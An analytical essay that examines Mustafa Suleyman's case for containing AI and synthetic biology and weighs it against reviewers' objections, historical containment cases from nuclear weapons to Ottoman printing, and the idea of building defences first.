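Suleyman thinks technologies spread unless somebody prevents it. Useful inventions become cheaper and better, more people adopt them, and their makers lose control of what happens next. He gives the example of Thomas Edison, who wanted the phonograph to record people's thoughts and help the blind, and was horrified when most buyers only wanted music. This shows that inventors cannot dictate how people use a device, which is a different problem from controlling how many people have one. A government might keep a weapon to itself and still use it in ways its inventor never intended.

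Suleyman identifies four features that make AI and synthetic biology especially hard to contain. Both technologies have many uses, improve quickly, let small groups do great damage, and increasingly work without human supervision. The incentives to develop them are also strong. Companies expect large profits, scientists want to share results, and governments fear falling behind. Suleyman observes that the same governments want both to restrain the technology and to own it.

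He also lists nine questions for judging whether containment is likely to work. By these tests, the easiest technology to contain would be an expensive physical object with a single purpose, a cheap and safe substitute, and parts that only a few factories can make. Fighter jets, for example, have stayed expensive, while transistors have become very cheap. Another question is whether a technology favours offence or defence. His examples from the Second World War are the V-2 missile for offence and radar for defence. Radar helped Britain find incoming bombers, but it also helped bombers find cities at night.

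Bhaskar and Suleyman's short summary of their book, *The Coming Wave*, sets out its ten-step programme. They picture the steps as layers that start with the technology itself and widen to include companies, governments and the public.

| Step | What it acts on | Example |
|---|---|---|
| **Technical safety** | The technology itself | Safety research on the scale of the Apollo programme |
| **Audits** | What outsiders can find out about it | Experts who attack a system under controlled conditions |
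| **Choke points** | Scarce supplies | Export controls on advanced chips |
| **Makers** | The people who design it | Critics who join the work and help to build in controls |
| **Businesses** | Companies' incentives | Company structures that combine profit with a social purpose |
| **Governments** | The law and the state's own expertise | Licences for the most capable AI systems |
| **Alliances** | Relations between states | A treaty comparable to those on nuclear weapons |
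| **Culture** | Researchers' habits | Open reporting of failures |
| **Movements** | Public opinion | Campaigns that put pressure on companies and governments |
| **Coherence** | The other nine steps | Coordination, so that the measures support one another |

Choke points, licences and treaties can directly limit who obtains a technology. Most of the other steps affect how carefully people build it or whether they support the limits. Suleyman wants choke points mainly to give regulators and developers of defensive technologies more time, so he does not regard containment as a substitute for defence.

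### What the reviewers objected to

Several reviewers accepted that the danger was real but doubted the programme. Mitcham and Fuchs, in *AI's Wave* (2024), a review for Issues in Science and Technology, called many of the proposals deeply naive. They objected in particular to the comparison with Apollo. The economist Richard Nelson had contrasted putting a man on the moon with lifting people out of poverty, and Mitcham and Fuchs thought making AI safe was more like reducing poverty. Engineers can tell when a rocket has reached the moon, but nations disagree about what would count as safe AI and who should decide. They found the proposals on regulation and treaties more realistic, but doubted that any country or international body could detect and stop dangerous work everywhere.

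Worley, reviewing *The Coming Wave* for an American air force journal, called most of the steps "grandiose and largely unattainable" because of the cost and bureaucracy involved. Huminski, in *Keeping AIs in Their Box* (2023), a review for Diplomatic Courier, thought the steps were sensible but politically hopeless. He noted that the United States Congress could barely pass a budget, and concluded that governments might manage to contain only the damage that AI does, through measures that come after the harm has begun, such as helping people who lose their jobs.

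Not all the reviewers agreed that national governments should lead. Khooshabeh and Underwood (2025), reviewing *The Coming Wave* for another American military journal, argue that Suleyman relies too heavily on strengthening the nation-state. They reason that no single state can expect to contain what Chinese or American laboratories discover if almost anyone can eventually use it. They want states to give up some sovereignty, and they consider options as far-reaching as a world government.

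Suleyman anticipates much of this in the book. He titles one chapter "Containment Is Not Possible" and a later one "Containment Must Be Possible". He admits that nobody has a workable plan, that regulation will leave gaps, and that no government or group of governments can contain a technology alone. He also concedes that there is no "we" able to act for humanity, and proposes to build one through alliances and public movements. This answers Khooshabeh and Underwood fairly well, since he plainly does want international agreements. Their remedy would also be harder to achieve than his, because governments that cannot agree on a treaty are unlikely to surrender sovereignty. His answer is weaker against the charge that his programme is unrealistic, because containment may be necessary and still be impossible.

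### Containment, defence, deterrence and resilience

Suleyman's definition covers nearly anything a society might do about a dangerous technology, so to compare containment with the alternatives, we need to ask where and when each measure works.

Suppose a group plans to release a dangerous germ in a city. A supplier that refuses to sell the group materials is practising containment, because the refusal acts at the source, before the group has a weapon. A vaccine that protects the residents is defence, because it acts at the target when the germ arrives. The threat of life imprisonment is deterrence, because it acts on the group's decision whether to attack. Spare hospital beds and food stocks provide resilience, which is the ability to keep going and recover after a successful attack.

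Screening DNA orders fits the definition of containment well. Companies that make DNA compare each order with the genetic sequences of known pathogens, and check who the customer is before they fill a suspicious order. They do this far from any victim, and a refusal protects every possible target at once. If the company also reports the customer to the police, screening may deter people too.

Quarantine is harder to classify, because the same rules and guards can serve different purposes depending on which side of the barrier the danger is on. When officials close off an infected village, they are practising containment, since they limit where the disease can go and people everywhere else benefit. When a healthy island makes every visitor wait two weeks in isolation, it is protecting itself at its own border, which is closer to defence.

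A vaccine is mainly a defence, but it can also interrupt the spread of a disease. Suppose each infected person would normally infect four others, and a vaccine prevents people from catching or passing on the disease. If 80 per cent of people are vaccinated, each case leads on average to only 0.8 new ones, so the outbreak shrinks and unvaccinated people are safer too. Doctors can also vaccinate everyone around a single patient, so that immune people form a barrier similar to a quarantine. A vaccine that only makes the illness milder works more like resilience.

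Firewalls raise the same difficulty. A firewall checks the traffic passing between networks and blocks whatever its rules forbid. It is defence when it keeps an intruder out of a hospital's computers, and containment when it stops an infected computer in the hospital from reaching machines elsewhere. Most firewalls can do both. Backup copies of the patients' records would provide resilience.

A retaliatory nuclear force deters attacks by making the consequences too severe to risk. It does not stop an incoming missile or limit who can build one. In the 1950s President Eisenhower relied on the threat of nuclear retaliation partly because it cost less than a large conventional army. This avoided some of the expense that Lippmann had feared from Kennan's policy. If a government instead used the same missiles to destroy a rival's unfinished weapons factory, the attack would by definition be containment,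 because it would work at the source and limit who could hold the weapon, but it could also start a war.

The distinction is still useful despite these borderline cases, because the cost of defence usually rises with the number of targets, and the cost of containment with the number of sources and routes. Suppose a country has 10,000 public buildings and five suppliers of a dangerous material. Protecting the buildings at $1 million each might cost $10 billion, while supervising the suppliers at $20 million each would cost $100 million. But if 5,000 firms learned to make the material, supervising them would cost $100 billion, ten times as much as protecting the buildings.

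### How much a container leaks

Even good supervision of the five suppliers would miss something. Angerer and colleagues divide containment into holding, filtering and leaking. In an essay they include, the historian Chris Otter argues that no containment is ever total. If he is right, it is more useful to ask how much of a technology escapes, how quickly, and what happens next than to ask whether a society has contained it.

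Enriched uranium can be kept in a vault, while a licensing office or a company that sells DNA filters its customers, approving most and turning a few away. If the rules are too loose, a dangerous order gets through, and if they are too strict, a vaccine researcher waits months for materials.

Suppose a company refuses 99 of every 100 dangerous orders, and a determined buyer can keep trying under new names. After 69 attempts, he has an even chance of having succeeded. If the company reports each refusal and one in ten leads to an arrest, the chance that he ever succeeds falls to about 9 per cent, however many times he is willing to try. Screening that misses some orders can therefore still work well if someone investigates the refusals.

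Leaks of information are worse, because nobody can take back a file once other people have copied it. If a secret design has a 5 per cent chance of leaking each year, it will more likely than not have leaked by the end of the fourteenth year. Halving the yearly risk doubles that time to about 28 years. Whether either delay is long enough depends on how long a defence takes to develop.

These figures depend on people knowing how much is leaking. In their introduction to the collection, Ingrid Richardson and Zoë Sofoulis warn that leaks may be essential to how a system operates, even though its operators hide or deny them. They also report that Schoot and Mather, who studied the salmon farms, revived an older meaning of "contain", to hold together. This meaning suits the control of technology, because a licensing scheme depends on suppliers, inspectors, customs officers and foreign governments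 all continuing to cooperate. The scheme can fail if any of them stops cooperating, even if nobody breaches it by force.

### The case for containment in four premises

Suleyman doesn't present his case as a formal argument, but one can reconstruct it from four premises:

1. Defenders cannot afford to meet some attacks at every target.
2. A small number of people or places control something the attackers need.
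3. That control can last long enough to be useful.
4. The control costs less than the harm it prevents, even after counting the harm that people might do with the power it gives them.

If all four claims are true of a technology, there is good reason to contain it rather than rely on defence alone. The claims may well be true of one technology and false of another, and each has its critics.

Suleyman supports the claim about unaffordable defence with examples of attacks that are cheap to launch and expensive to stop, such as a swarm of drones or an engineered virus. Bhaskar and Suleyman accept that any particular disaster may be unlikely, but think the possible damage is too great to ignore. Worley replies that the book overstates the threat from both AI and synthetic biology. Maxwell Tabarrok argues that new technology rarely changes the balance between attack and defence, which also counts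 against the claim about defence. Cullen O'Keefe supports the claim, replying that even a temporary advantage for attack can destroy a society.

Suleyman gives evidence both for and against the view that few people control the source. He notes that advanced chips depend on rare skills and machines, and that relatively few people can run a synthetic biology company, but he claims only that this helps containment in the near term. Much of the rest of his book describes falling prices and the spread of amateur laboratories. Khooshabeh and Underwood expect the concentration to disappear. These views are compatible, since equipment that a few firms control today may have thousands of owners in twenty years.

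How long control must last depends on its purpose. If the aim is to delay an attack until a vaccine is ready, a few years may be enough, and Suleyman is confident that governments can slow some technologies for a while. But in Microsoft AI's *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* he writes that people would have to contain an AI system that kept improving itself "constantly, in perpetuity", and that he has met nobody with a reassuring explanation of how to do it. Worley points out that the history Suleyman himself recounts is mostly one of failed attempts at containment. Huminski is also discouraged by how slowly governments have acted on social media and climate change. Another reason for doubt is that safety rules are hard to write and enforce, as The Course Correct points out.

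Suppose, to use invented figures, that a licensing scheme costs $2 billion a year and reduces the yearly chance of a $1 trillion disaster from 1 per cent to 0.5 per cent. On average it prevents $5 billion of harm a year, so it is worth having. Now suppose the scheme also creates a 0.5 per cent chance each year that the officials who run it will use it to seize power, which would be as harmful as the disaster. This added risk cancels the whole benefit, leaving a net loss of $2 billion a year. Nobody knows the real probabilities, and many people would refuse to put a price on the loss of political freedom.

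Suleyman wants to avoid both a catastrophe caused by uncontrolled technology and a surveillance state that prevents catastrophe by watching everyone. He hopes for a narrow path between them. Worley thinks he dwells on the worst cases and neglects the technology's benefits, some of which would be lost if it were held back. Two of the premises also conflict. Five chip makers are easier to supervise than 5,000, but whoever supervises the five can decide who in the world may have advanced computers.

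## How well dangerous technologies have been contained

The case for containment depends on a danger coming from a few sources and on control over them lasting. Governments' attempts to control bombs, germs, chemicals, computer code and guns provide some tests of both claims, and the results have varied widely. Suleyman uses several of these cases in his book, mostly as examples of failure. Historians doubt the usual accounts of two of the most popular cases, guns in Japan and printing in the Ottoman Empire.

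### Nuclear weapons

People have known roughly how an atomic bomb works since 1945. The difficult part is getting the material. A uranium bomb usually needs uranium in which about 90 per cent of the atoms are uranium-235, the kind that can sustain an explosive chain reaction, compared with 0.7 per cent in natural uranium. An enrichment plant increases the share by turning the uranium into a gas and spinning it in centrifuges. Uranium-235 is only about 1 per cent lighter than the rest, so each centrifuge separates it only slightly and the plant needs thousands of them. About 5,000 centrifuges of an early design would take roughly a year to produce enough for one bomb. The alternative is plutonium, which requires a reactor and a heavily shielded plant to extract it from the used fuel. Either way, the builders need a large, expensive site that is hard to hide.

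Power stations need enriched uranium too, which weakens this bottleneck. Of every 1,000 atoms of natural uranium, about 7 are uranium-235. To reach the 5 per cent that a power station might use, a plant has to remove some 860 of the other atoms, which leaves 7 in 140. Removing another 132 leaves 7 in 8, or nearly 90 per cent. A country that makes its own reactor fuel has therefore done most of the enrichment needed for bomb material.

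The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970, is meant to manage this overlap. States without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them, and they let inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency check their nuclear material. In return they get access to civilian technology, and the five states that had tested a bomb before 1967 promise to work towards disarmament.

Admirers of the treaty often quote a forecast from Kennedy's *The President's News Conference* (1963), made when four countries had the bomb. He feared that there might be ten nuclear powers by 1970 and fifteen or twenty by 1975. There were six in 1970, counting Israel, which has never admitted to having nuclear weapons, and at most seven in 1975, after India's first test. *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026), from the Swedish research institute SIPRI, puts the number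 today at nine.

The gap between forecast and outcome does not measure what the treaty achieved. Kennedy was asked about a ban on nuclear tests, and he said the spread would happen "unless we are successful" in getting one. The ban signed that August by the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union still allowed underground tests. He may also have overestimated how many governments wanted a bomb. Sweden had a serious weapons programme and dropped it in the 1960s, partly because the money could buy more useful arms. South Korea and Taiwan gave up their efforts under pressure from the United States, which protected both. South Africa built six bombs and dismantled them around 1990. Scarce material slowed all these programmes, giving other governments time to notice and apply pressure, but many of the decisions to stop were political.

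Several states got around the controls on nuclear weapons. India made the plutonium for its 1974 test in a research reactor Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. Iraq joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty but ran a secret weapons programme, which inspectors missed before the 1991 Gulf War because they visited only the sites Iraq had declared. North Korea also joined the treaty, withdrew in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

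The most serious leak of knowledge came from a company's files. Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, worked in the early 1970s for a Dutch firm that did engineering for Urenco, a European uranium enrichment company. He took home centrifuge designs and the names of suppliers, and Pakistan used them to build its own enrichment plant. From the late 1980s, Khan and his partners sold designs and parts to Iran, Libya and North Korea. They ordered parts from ordinary workshops in several countries, including a factory in Malaysia whose managers said they did not know what the parts were for.

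In October 2003, American, British, German and Italian officials had a ship bound for Libya diverted to an Italian port, where they found thousands of centrifuge parts. Libya gave up its programme two months later, and Khan confessed on television in February 2004. His network had also sold Libya a bomb design, but the Libyans had run only a small test group of centrifuges. Controls on material therefore delayed Libya even after controls on information had failed. They did not stop Pakistan, which had more engineers and, after India's test, a stronger reason to persist.

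The treaty has limited the number of states with nuclear weapons much better than the number of weapons. SIPRI estimates that there were 12,187 warheads in January 2026, and *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026) estimates that roughly 130 more were in stockpiles available for use than a year earlier. The treaty's last three review conferences ended without an agreed document. North Korea has perhaps 60 warheads and enough material for at least 30 more. After about eighty years, most countries still have no bomb, but this control depends on governments continuing to think they are safer without one.

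### Biological weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans biological weapons entirely, and the ban applies to the nuclear powers on the same terms as to other members. But the convention has no inspectors, so a state that suspects another of cheating can only complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the accused may have a veto. Governments spent years negotiating a system of inspections until the United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that it would expose company secrets without catching cheats.

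That objection was partly right. Inspectors can weigh uranium and compare the result with a country's records, but a microbe that doubles every hour can multiply almost 17-million-fold in a day. A laboratory could destroy its stock before a visit and grow it again afterwards from a sample too small to find. The tanks in which a company grows bacteria for vaccines can also grow them for weapons. The convention allows work for protective purposes, so whether a project breaks it can depend on what the scientists intend.

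The Soviet Union was one of the three official sponsors of the Biological Weapons Convention, but it greatly expanded its own biological weapons programme at about the time the treaty came into force. Much of the programme was inside Biopreparat, an organisation that claimed to make medicines. Tens of thousands of people worked on anthrax, plague, smallpox and other diseases. Some Soviet officials apparently assumed that the Americans were cheating too, although President Nixon had ended the American programme in 1969. The treaty did not provide for inspections, so neither country could prove that it was complying.

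An anthrax outbreak that began in April 1979 killed at least 66 people in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk. The authorities blamed contaminated meat, and some western scientists found this believable. After the Soviet Union broke up, the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson and his colleagues interviewed the victims' families and mapped where each victim had been during the day. In 1994 they reported that most had been in a narrow strip running south from a military laboratory, in the direction the wind had blown on 2 April. Sheep and cows had died farther along the same line, in villages up to 50 kilometres away. The spores had escaped from the laboratory into the air. A former senior official of the Soviet biological weapons programme later said that workers had forgotten to replace a filter.

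The accident happened because the treaty had not stopped the weapons work and the building had not kept in the spores. Even afterwards, western governments only suspected that the programme existed. They learned its size after Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain in 1989, and in 1992 President Yeltsin admitted that it existed. The Soviet Union had run the programme for about fifteen years before outsiders had good evidence of it.

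Pathogens have also escaped from peaceful research. Janet Parker, a medical photographer at the University of Birmingham, fell ill with smallpox in August 1978, ten months after the last natural case in the world. She worked on the floor above a laboratory that studied the virus. An official inquiry concluded that the virus had probably travelled through a service duct, but a court acquitted the university because the prosecution could not prove the route. Parker died in September. Health officials traced and vaccinated several hundred of her contacts. Only her mother caught the disease, and she survived.

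Dozens of laboratories held smallpox in the mid-1970s. Partly because of Parker's death, they destroyed or gave up their samples, and by 1984 only one American and one Soviet laboratory officially held any. This was an impressive reduction, made easier because hardly anyone needed the virus once the disease had gone. But in 2014 workers clearing a storeroom near Washington found six forgotten vials from the 1950s, two of which held live virus. In 2018 Canadian scientists described building horsepox, a related virus, from DNA made to order. Guarding the remaining samples therefore no longer guarantees control of the virus.

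### Ozone-destroying chemicals

Chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, are gases that manufacturers once used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. Suleyman cites them as an example of an unintended consequence, because refrigerator makers never meant to damage the ozone layer, which absorbs harmful sunlight in the upper atmosphere. Chemists warned of the danger in 1974, and in 1985 British scientists reported a deep seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica. Governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol two years later.

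At first the Montreal Protocol required rich countries only to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the 1990s. Later agreements required production to end completely, by 1996 in rich countries and by 2010 in poorer ones. A fund paid poorer countries to change their factories. Members also restricted trade in the chemicals with countries outside the agreement, so a country that refused to join could not buy them from or sell them to most of the world.

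A few large chemical firms made most of the CFCs, and the American company DuPont made about a quarter. DuPont had fought regulation for years, but it began to support an international limit in 1986. It was developing substitutes and could expect to sell them instead. People who bought new refrigerators hardly noticed the change. Countries have phased out about 99 per cent of the chemicals controlled by the Montreal Protocol, and scientists expect the ozone layer over most of the world to return to its 1980 condition by about 2040.

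People still cheated. Smugglers brought CFCs into the United States and Europe in the 1990s. In 2018 atmospheric scientists reported that emissions of CFC-11 had been rising since about 2012 and were some 13,000 tonnes a year higher. Another team used air samples from stations in South Korea and Japan to trace around half of the increase to eastern China, where investigators had found foam factories using the gas illegally. The Chinese government acted against the factories, and by 2019 emissions had fallen back. The violators could not have hidden for long, because the gas mixes into air worldwide.

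The rise was less than 4 per cent of the peak emissions of the late 1980s. If it had continued, it would have delayed the recovery of the ozone layer but not caused a sudden disaster. The philosopher Nick Bostrom made a similar point in a 2002 article quoted in Nielsen's *Notes on Differential Technological Development* (2024). Bostrom thought that imperfect rules might be enough for ozone-destroying chemicals but not for tiny machines that could copy themselves in the wild, where a single breach might be fatal. He also doubted that anyone could fully enforce a ban on technologies that need no rare materials or large plants. Nielsen considers him too dismissive of partial measures, and replies that house locks are worth having even though they won't stop a determined burglar. That is true of locks because most burglars can do only limited harm, but partial measures are less reassuring against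 a self-copying danger unless they delay it long enough for people to prepare.

### Encryption

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. During the Cold War the United States treated encryption equipment as a weapon, and companies needed a licence to export it. These controls worked fairly well while encryption required specialised machines that governments bought. But in the 1970s academics published powerful new methods, and by the 1990s anyone with a personal computer could use them.

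The US government tried to keep strong encryption from foreigners while letting American companies sell weaker encryption abroad. In practice, a company could easily export a mass-market program only if its keys were no longer than 40 bits, which allows about 1.1 trillion different keys. In August 1995 a French researcher, Damien Doligez, tried possible keys on about 120 workstations and a few larger computers, and found the key to a test message in eight days. Each additional bit doubles the work, so the same machines would have needed about seven trillion trillion years to find one of the 128-bit keys that Americans could use at home.

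Foreigners could get strong encryption without waiting for American companies. Phil Zimmermann, a programmer in Colorado, released an encryption program called PGP in 1991, and copies soon circulated abroad. Federal prosecutors investigated him for three years, then dropped the case. The export rules covered software on a disk but not printed books, so his supporters published the program's code on paper. In 1997 volunteers in Europe scanned more than 6,000 printed pages of a later version and rebuilt the program from them. By 1999 researchers at George Washington University had counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States.

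The US government gave up most of its export controls on encryption in January 2000. By then the controls were hurting American firms more than foreign intelligence targets, and a federal appeals court had ruled that computer code could count as protected speech. Opponents of the controls also had a lot of money and a good argument, since online shops and banks needed strong encryption to protect their customers.

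Export controls on encryption mostly failed, but they had some effect. Someone who wanted strong encryption in 1996 could get it, but most people use whatever comes with their software, and the encryption in software that American companies sold abroad was weak. The controls therefore did little against careful spies and criminals, but probably made ordinary foreign users' communications easier to read for several years. They also did damage long afterwards. In 2015 researchers found that many websites still accepted the old export-grade keys, and that an attacker could make modern browsers use them.

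Of these cases, PGP is the closest to the control of pure information, because people could run it on computers they already owned. Anyone with Khan's designs still needed thousands of precisely made parts to enrich uranium.

### Guns in Japan

The best-known story of a country renouncing a weapon comes from *Giving Up the Gun* (1979) by Noel Perrin, a professor of English at Dartmouth College. Japanese armies fought with large numbers of guns in the sixteenth century. According to Perrin, Japan then went back to the sword and did almost entirely without guns for more than 200 years after 1637. He took this as proof that people can control technology. In *a giant step back* (1979), a reviewer for Dartmouth Alumni Magazine doubted that a long peace in a closed, feudal country could prove so much.

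Historians of Japan have since rejected the story itself. Enomoto (2018), in *Giving Up the Gun?*, explains that it depends heavily on the ruler Hideyoshi's 1588 order that villagers hand over their swords, bows, spears and firearms. In practice, officials mainly cared who carried swords, because two swords marked a man as a warrior. They let villagers keep guns for hunting and driving boar and deer off the crops.

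Surviving counts show that villagers in seventeenth-century Japan owned many guns. In 1641, villagers in the main parts of the Kumamoto domain had 2,173. In the Matsumoto domain in 1687, villagers owned more than 1,000 and the warriors only 200. After a large uprising in 1637–38, one lord took 324 guns from the surviving rebels, but his successor gave them back in 1639.

Japan did control guns in other ways. The Tokugawa shoguns, the military rulers from 1603 to 1867, licensed the main gunsmiths and limited what they could make. Orders fell, and the number of gunsmiths in the town of Sakai dropped from a peak of 82 to about 20 by 1715. Villages kept records of who had each gun, and Enomoto describes a village that refused to renew a man's permission to have one because his neighbours thought him selfish. An ordinance of 1610 threatened to kill everyone in a village whose people used bows,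 spears or guns in a dispute over land or water. Villagers and lords also had an informal understanding that neither would fire on the other. Protesters who brought guns to a demonstration generally fired them only as signals.

Officials repeatedly found unregistered guns. The system still kept violence low for about two centuries, but it controlled how people used guns, not whether they had them. It also depended on peace. Howell (2009), in *The Social Life of Firearms in Tokugawa Japan*, argues that villagers regarded guns mainly as farm tools until the 1840s, when fear of outlaws led them to see guns as weapons again. After American warships arrived in 1853, Japan faced foreign rivals again, and its lords hurried to buy modern rifles.

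Enomoto traces Japan's strict modern gun laws to the Allied occupation after 1945, not to an old custom. The occupation ordered the police to search homes and collect weapons, and by the end of March 1946 they had taken about 396,000 rifles and 384,000 hunting guns. This was much closer to the disarmament in Perrin's story, and it followed total defeat in a war.

### Printing in the Ottoman Empire

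Schwartz (2017), in *Did Ottoman Sultans Ban Print?*, looked for the decrees behind the supposed Ottoman ban on printing and concluded that the ban was a rumour that began in Europe. In the popular version, Sultan Bayezid II banned printing in 1485 and Selim I renewed the ban in 1515, on pain of death, so that Muslims in the empire had no press until 1727. If true, this would be a striking case of a state holding back a useful technology for over two centuries.

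Blair (2023), in her *contribution to the MEBB session in tribute to Kathryn Schwartz*, recounts that the earliest source found for the ban was a French book of 1584 by André Thevet, an unreliable traveller who knew no Arabic and gave no evidence. A century later Count Marsigli, who had lived among Ottoman soldiers as a prisoner and spoke their language, denied that any ban existed. Later writers repeated the story anyway, Europeans because it made the Ottomans look backward and nineteenth-century Ottoman reformers because it made their own age look modern.

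Schwartz found evidence of only two early decrees on printing, and neither was a ban. One, from 1588, protected Italian merchants who imported printed books. *Dealing with Printing in Sixteenth-Century Constantinople* (Leber, 2025) identifies the merchants as the Bandini brothers and notes that their books were in Arabic, Ottoman and Persian. The other, from 1727, authorised Ibrahim Müteferrika to open a press in Istanbul. İstanbul Tarihi's *The Printing Presses of Istanbul (1453-1839)* also calls the claims of bans unfounded.

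Jews and Armenians in Istanbul had run presses long before Müteferrika, and a Christian press in Aleppo printed Arabic religious books from 1706 to 1711. *Did the Ottomans Print Arabic-Script Texts Before the 18th Century?* (2025) describes tax receipts from the 1690s printed in Arabic script from carved blocks. The receipts may have been official or forged.

A different explanation is that few people wanted printed books. Titleman's *Mobility, Change, and A Shared History* lists the lack of a market among the reasons historians have suggested, along with opposition from scribes and the difficulty of printing Arabic. Arabic letters change shape according to their neighbours, so a printer needs hundreds of pieces of type. The slow growth of printing after the sultan permitted it in 1727 supports the lack of a market as an explanation, because printing should have grown quickly if a ban had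 been the main obstacle. The sultan's decree set out as many as ten benefits of printing, according to Ayalon's *The Arabic Print Revolution*, yet Müteferrika produced only seventeen titles. Ayalon dates the real beginning of Turkish and Arabic printing in the empire to the nineteenth century.

Restrictions may still have mattered. Müteferrika was not free to print religious works, which were probably the books most readers wanted, and he sought permission to print, which suggests that he expected trouble without it. But a technology can spread slowly without a government suppressing it. Schwartz, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Did Ottoman Sultans ban print?* (2023), observes that scholars who have begun to doubt the ban still ask why the Ottomans did not print, as though every society ought to have wanted to.

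### Comparing the cases

| | Physical bottleneck | Number of producers | Visibility of violations | Civilian value | Rivalry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Nuclear weapons** | Strong: enriched uranium or plutonium | A few states | Fairly high, because plants are large | High for reactor fuel | Intense, though alliances reduced the demand |
| **Biological weapons** | Weak: microbes multiply | Potentially thousands of laboratories | Very low | High for the equipment and skills | Intense between the superpowers |
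| **CFCs** | Moderate: chemical plants | A few large firms | High, through air samples | High until substitutes appeared | Low |
| **Encryption** | None once computers were common | Anyone who could program | Very low | Very high, with no substitute | High between spy agencies and between firms |
| **Guns in Tokugawa Japan** | Moderate: skilled gunsmiths | A few main centres, later many local smiths | High within a village | Moderate: hunting and protecting crops | Low until the 1850s |
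| **Ottoman printing** | Moderate: presses and type | A few presses | High | Low demand before the 1800s | Low |

Nuclear and biological weapons make the most useful comparison because the same superpowers were rivals in both and signed treaties on both. Bomb material is scarce enough for inspectors to count, and states that cheated usually took years to do it. Biological weapons need no comparably scarce material, and the Soviet Union broke the Biological Weapons Convention on an enormous scale and no one could prove it. This suggests that scarce materials and the ability to detect violations matter more than governments' promises. Biological weapons have killed far fewer people than conventional ones, but low military demand may explain this better than the convention does, since many officers thought germs were slow and hard to aim.

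CFCs and encryption both had great commercial value, and companies lobbied hard over both, but CFCs were easier to restrict because they had a good substitute. A refrigerator works just as well with another gas, whereas weaker encryption gives a bank weaker protection. DuPont could make money from the ban on CFCs by selling substitutes, while American software firms could only lose sales to foreign competitors because of controls on encryption.

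Six cases are too few to show how much each feature contributes, especially because the features tend to occur together. Technologies that need scarce materials usually have few producers, and a few large producers are easier to watch. Rivalry is also partly a result of control, since a government that can verify its neighbour's restraint has less reason to arm. In Japan and the Ottoman Empire, low demand may explain much of what looks like successful control.

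### Successes and failures that nobody counts

Any list of famous cases is also a biased sample. People remember the atomic bomb because several countries built it, but few hear of a weapon that was abandoned at the design stage. Armies were close to having lasers designed to blind soldiers when governments agreed to ban them in 1995, and few people now remember these weapons. Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism*, thinks people are quite good at giving up dangerous technologies, even profitable ones, and lists asbestos, lead, CFCs and the insecticide DDT. These examples are encouraging but limited, because people used all four widely for decades first, some countries still mine asbestos, and no state feared that giving them up would leave it militarily weaker than a rival.

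Control can also work without a ban. Nielsen suggests that public opposition made some nuclear technology so expensive to develop that engineers never explored it. This may or may not have been good for the world, and nobody can say which reactors would otherwise exist.

The size of the bias depends on what we count. Suppose people abandon ten dangerous technologies early and develop ten others, four of which governments later contain. A historian who knows only about the second ten will report a success rate of 40 per cent, but counting the abandoned technologies as successes makes it 14 in 20, or 70 per cent. If six of the abandoned technologies would never have worked, dropping them was not a success, and without them the rate is 8 in 14, or about 57 per cent.

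Hidden violations, by contrast, inflate the count of successes. In 1985 the Biological Weapons Convention had about a hundred members, and the main public evidence against the Soviet Union was an anthrax outbreak whose cause was disputed. A historian could reasonably have listed the convention as a success until 1989, when the Soviet scientist Vladimir Pasechnik defected to Britain and described a secret biological weapons programme.

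## The case for building defences first

Controls on bombs, germs and computer code have all failed at times. People who expect more such failures often prefer to give the likely victims some protection before a dangerous technology spreads. The modern form of this idea owes most to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who named it in 2002, and Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, who made it into a programme called d/acc in 2023.

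### Siege defence in ancient China

Mozi taught in China in the fifth century BC, when large states were conquering their smaller neighbours. He and his followers, the Mohists, condemned wars of aggression and tried to talk rulers out of them. They also studied how to defend cities, taught others what they learned, and went to help towns under attack. *Differential Technology Development*, a chapter by the Oxford researcher Sandberg, describes this work as possibly the earliest attempt to speed up some technologies in order to reduce the harm that others do.

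The school's book of teachings, also called the *Mozi*, includes chapters on siege defence. It advises defenders to find enemy miners by sinking shafts inside the wall, lowering in large jars with leather stretched over their mouths, and having people with good hearing listen for digging. The defenders can then dig towards the enemy's tunnel and pump smoke into it with bellows.

According to the *Mozi*, the engineer Gongshu Ban built ladders so that the large state of Chu could attack the small state of Song. Mozi walked for ten days to reach Chu and laid his belt on the ground to stand for a city wall. Gongshu attacked it nine times with model machines, and Mozi repelled every attack. Gongshu hinted that he knew another way to win. Mozi told the king that Gongshu was thinking of having him killed, but that killing him would be useless because 300 of his disciples were already on the walls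 of Song with his equipment. The king called off the attack.

The story comes from Mozi's own school, so it is weak evidence of what happened, but it illustrates the strategy well. Mozi had taught his methods to so many people that killing him would gain Chu nothing, and he showed the king, before anyone had died, that the attack would fail. As Sandberg says, though, "teaching siege defence is unlikely to abolish war". Another state, Qi, destroyed Song in 286 BC, and by 221 BC the state of Qin had conquered all its rivals.

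### Changing the order of inventions

Bostrom's principle of differential technological development is to slow down dangerous technologies and speed up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the dangers of other technologies. He thought it was probably impossible to stop a feasible technology with large commercial potential, but that people could still influence which inventions came first. Nielsen, who reproduces the 2002 passage with comments, notes that Bostrom wanted defences against tiny self-copying machines in place before many independent powers could build such machines as weapons.

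Suppose that small groups will be able to make a certain germ in 20 years, and that a vaccine will be ready in 25. People will then be unprotected for five years. Delaying the germ by three years would cut this to two, and so would finishing the vaccine three years early. Doing both would make the vaccine ready a year before the germ. Bostrom's principle therefore includes some containment, although people often shorten it to "work on defence".

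Sandberg sees no strong reason why vaccines had to come after long sea voyages. If vaccines had come first, they could have prevented many of the deaths from the diseases that Europeans carried to the Americas. Encryption is a present-day example. If engineers manage to build large quantum computers, the machines will be able to break many of the codes that now protect messages and bank transfers. Mathematicians have therefore designed replacements, and the American standards agency published the first set in 2024. Even this early start won't protect everything, because a spy can record messages now and decode them later.

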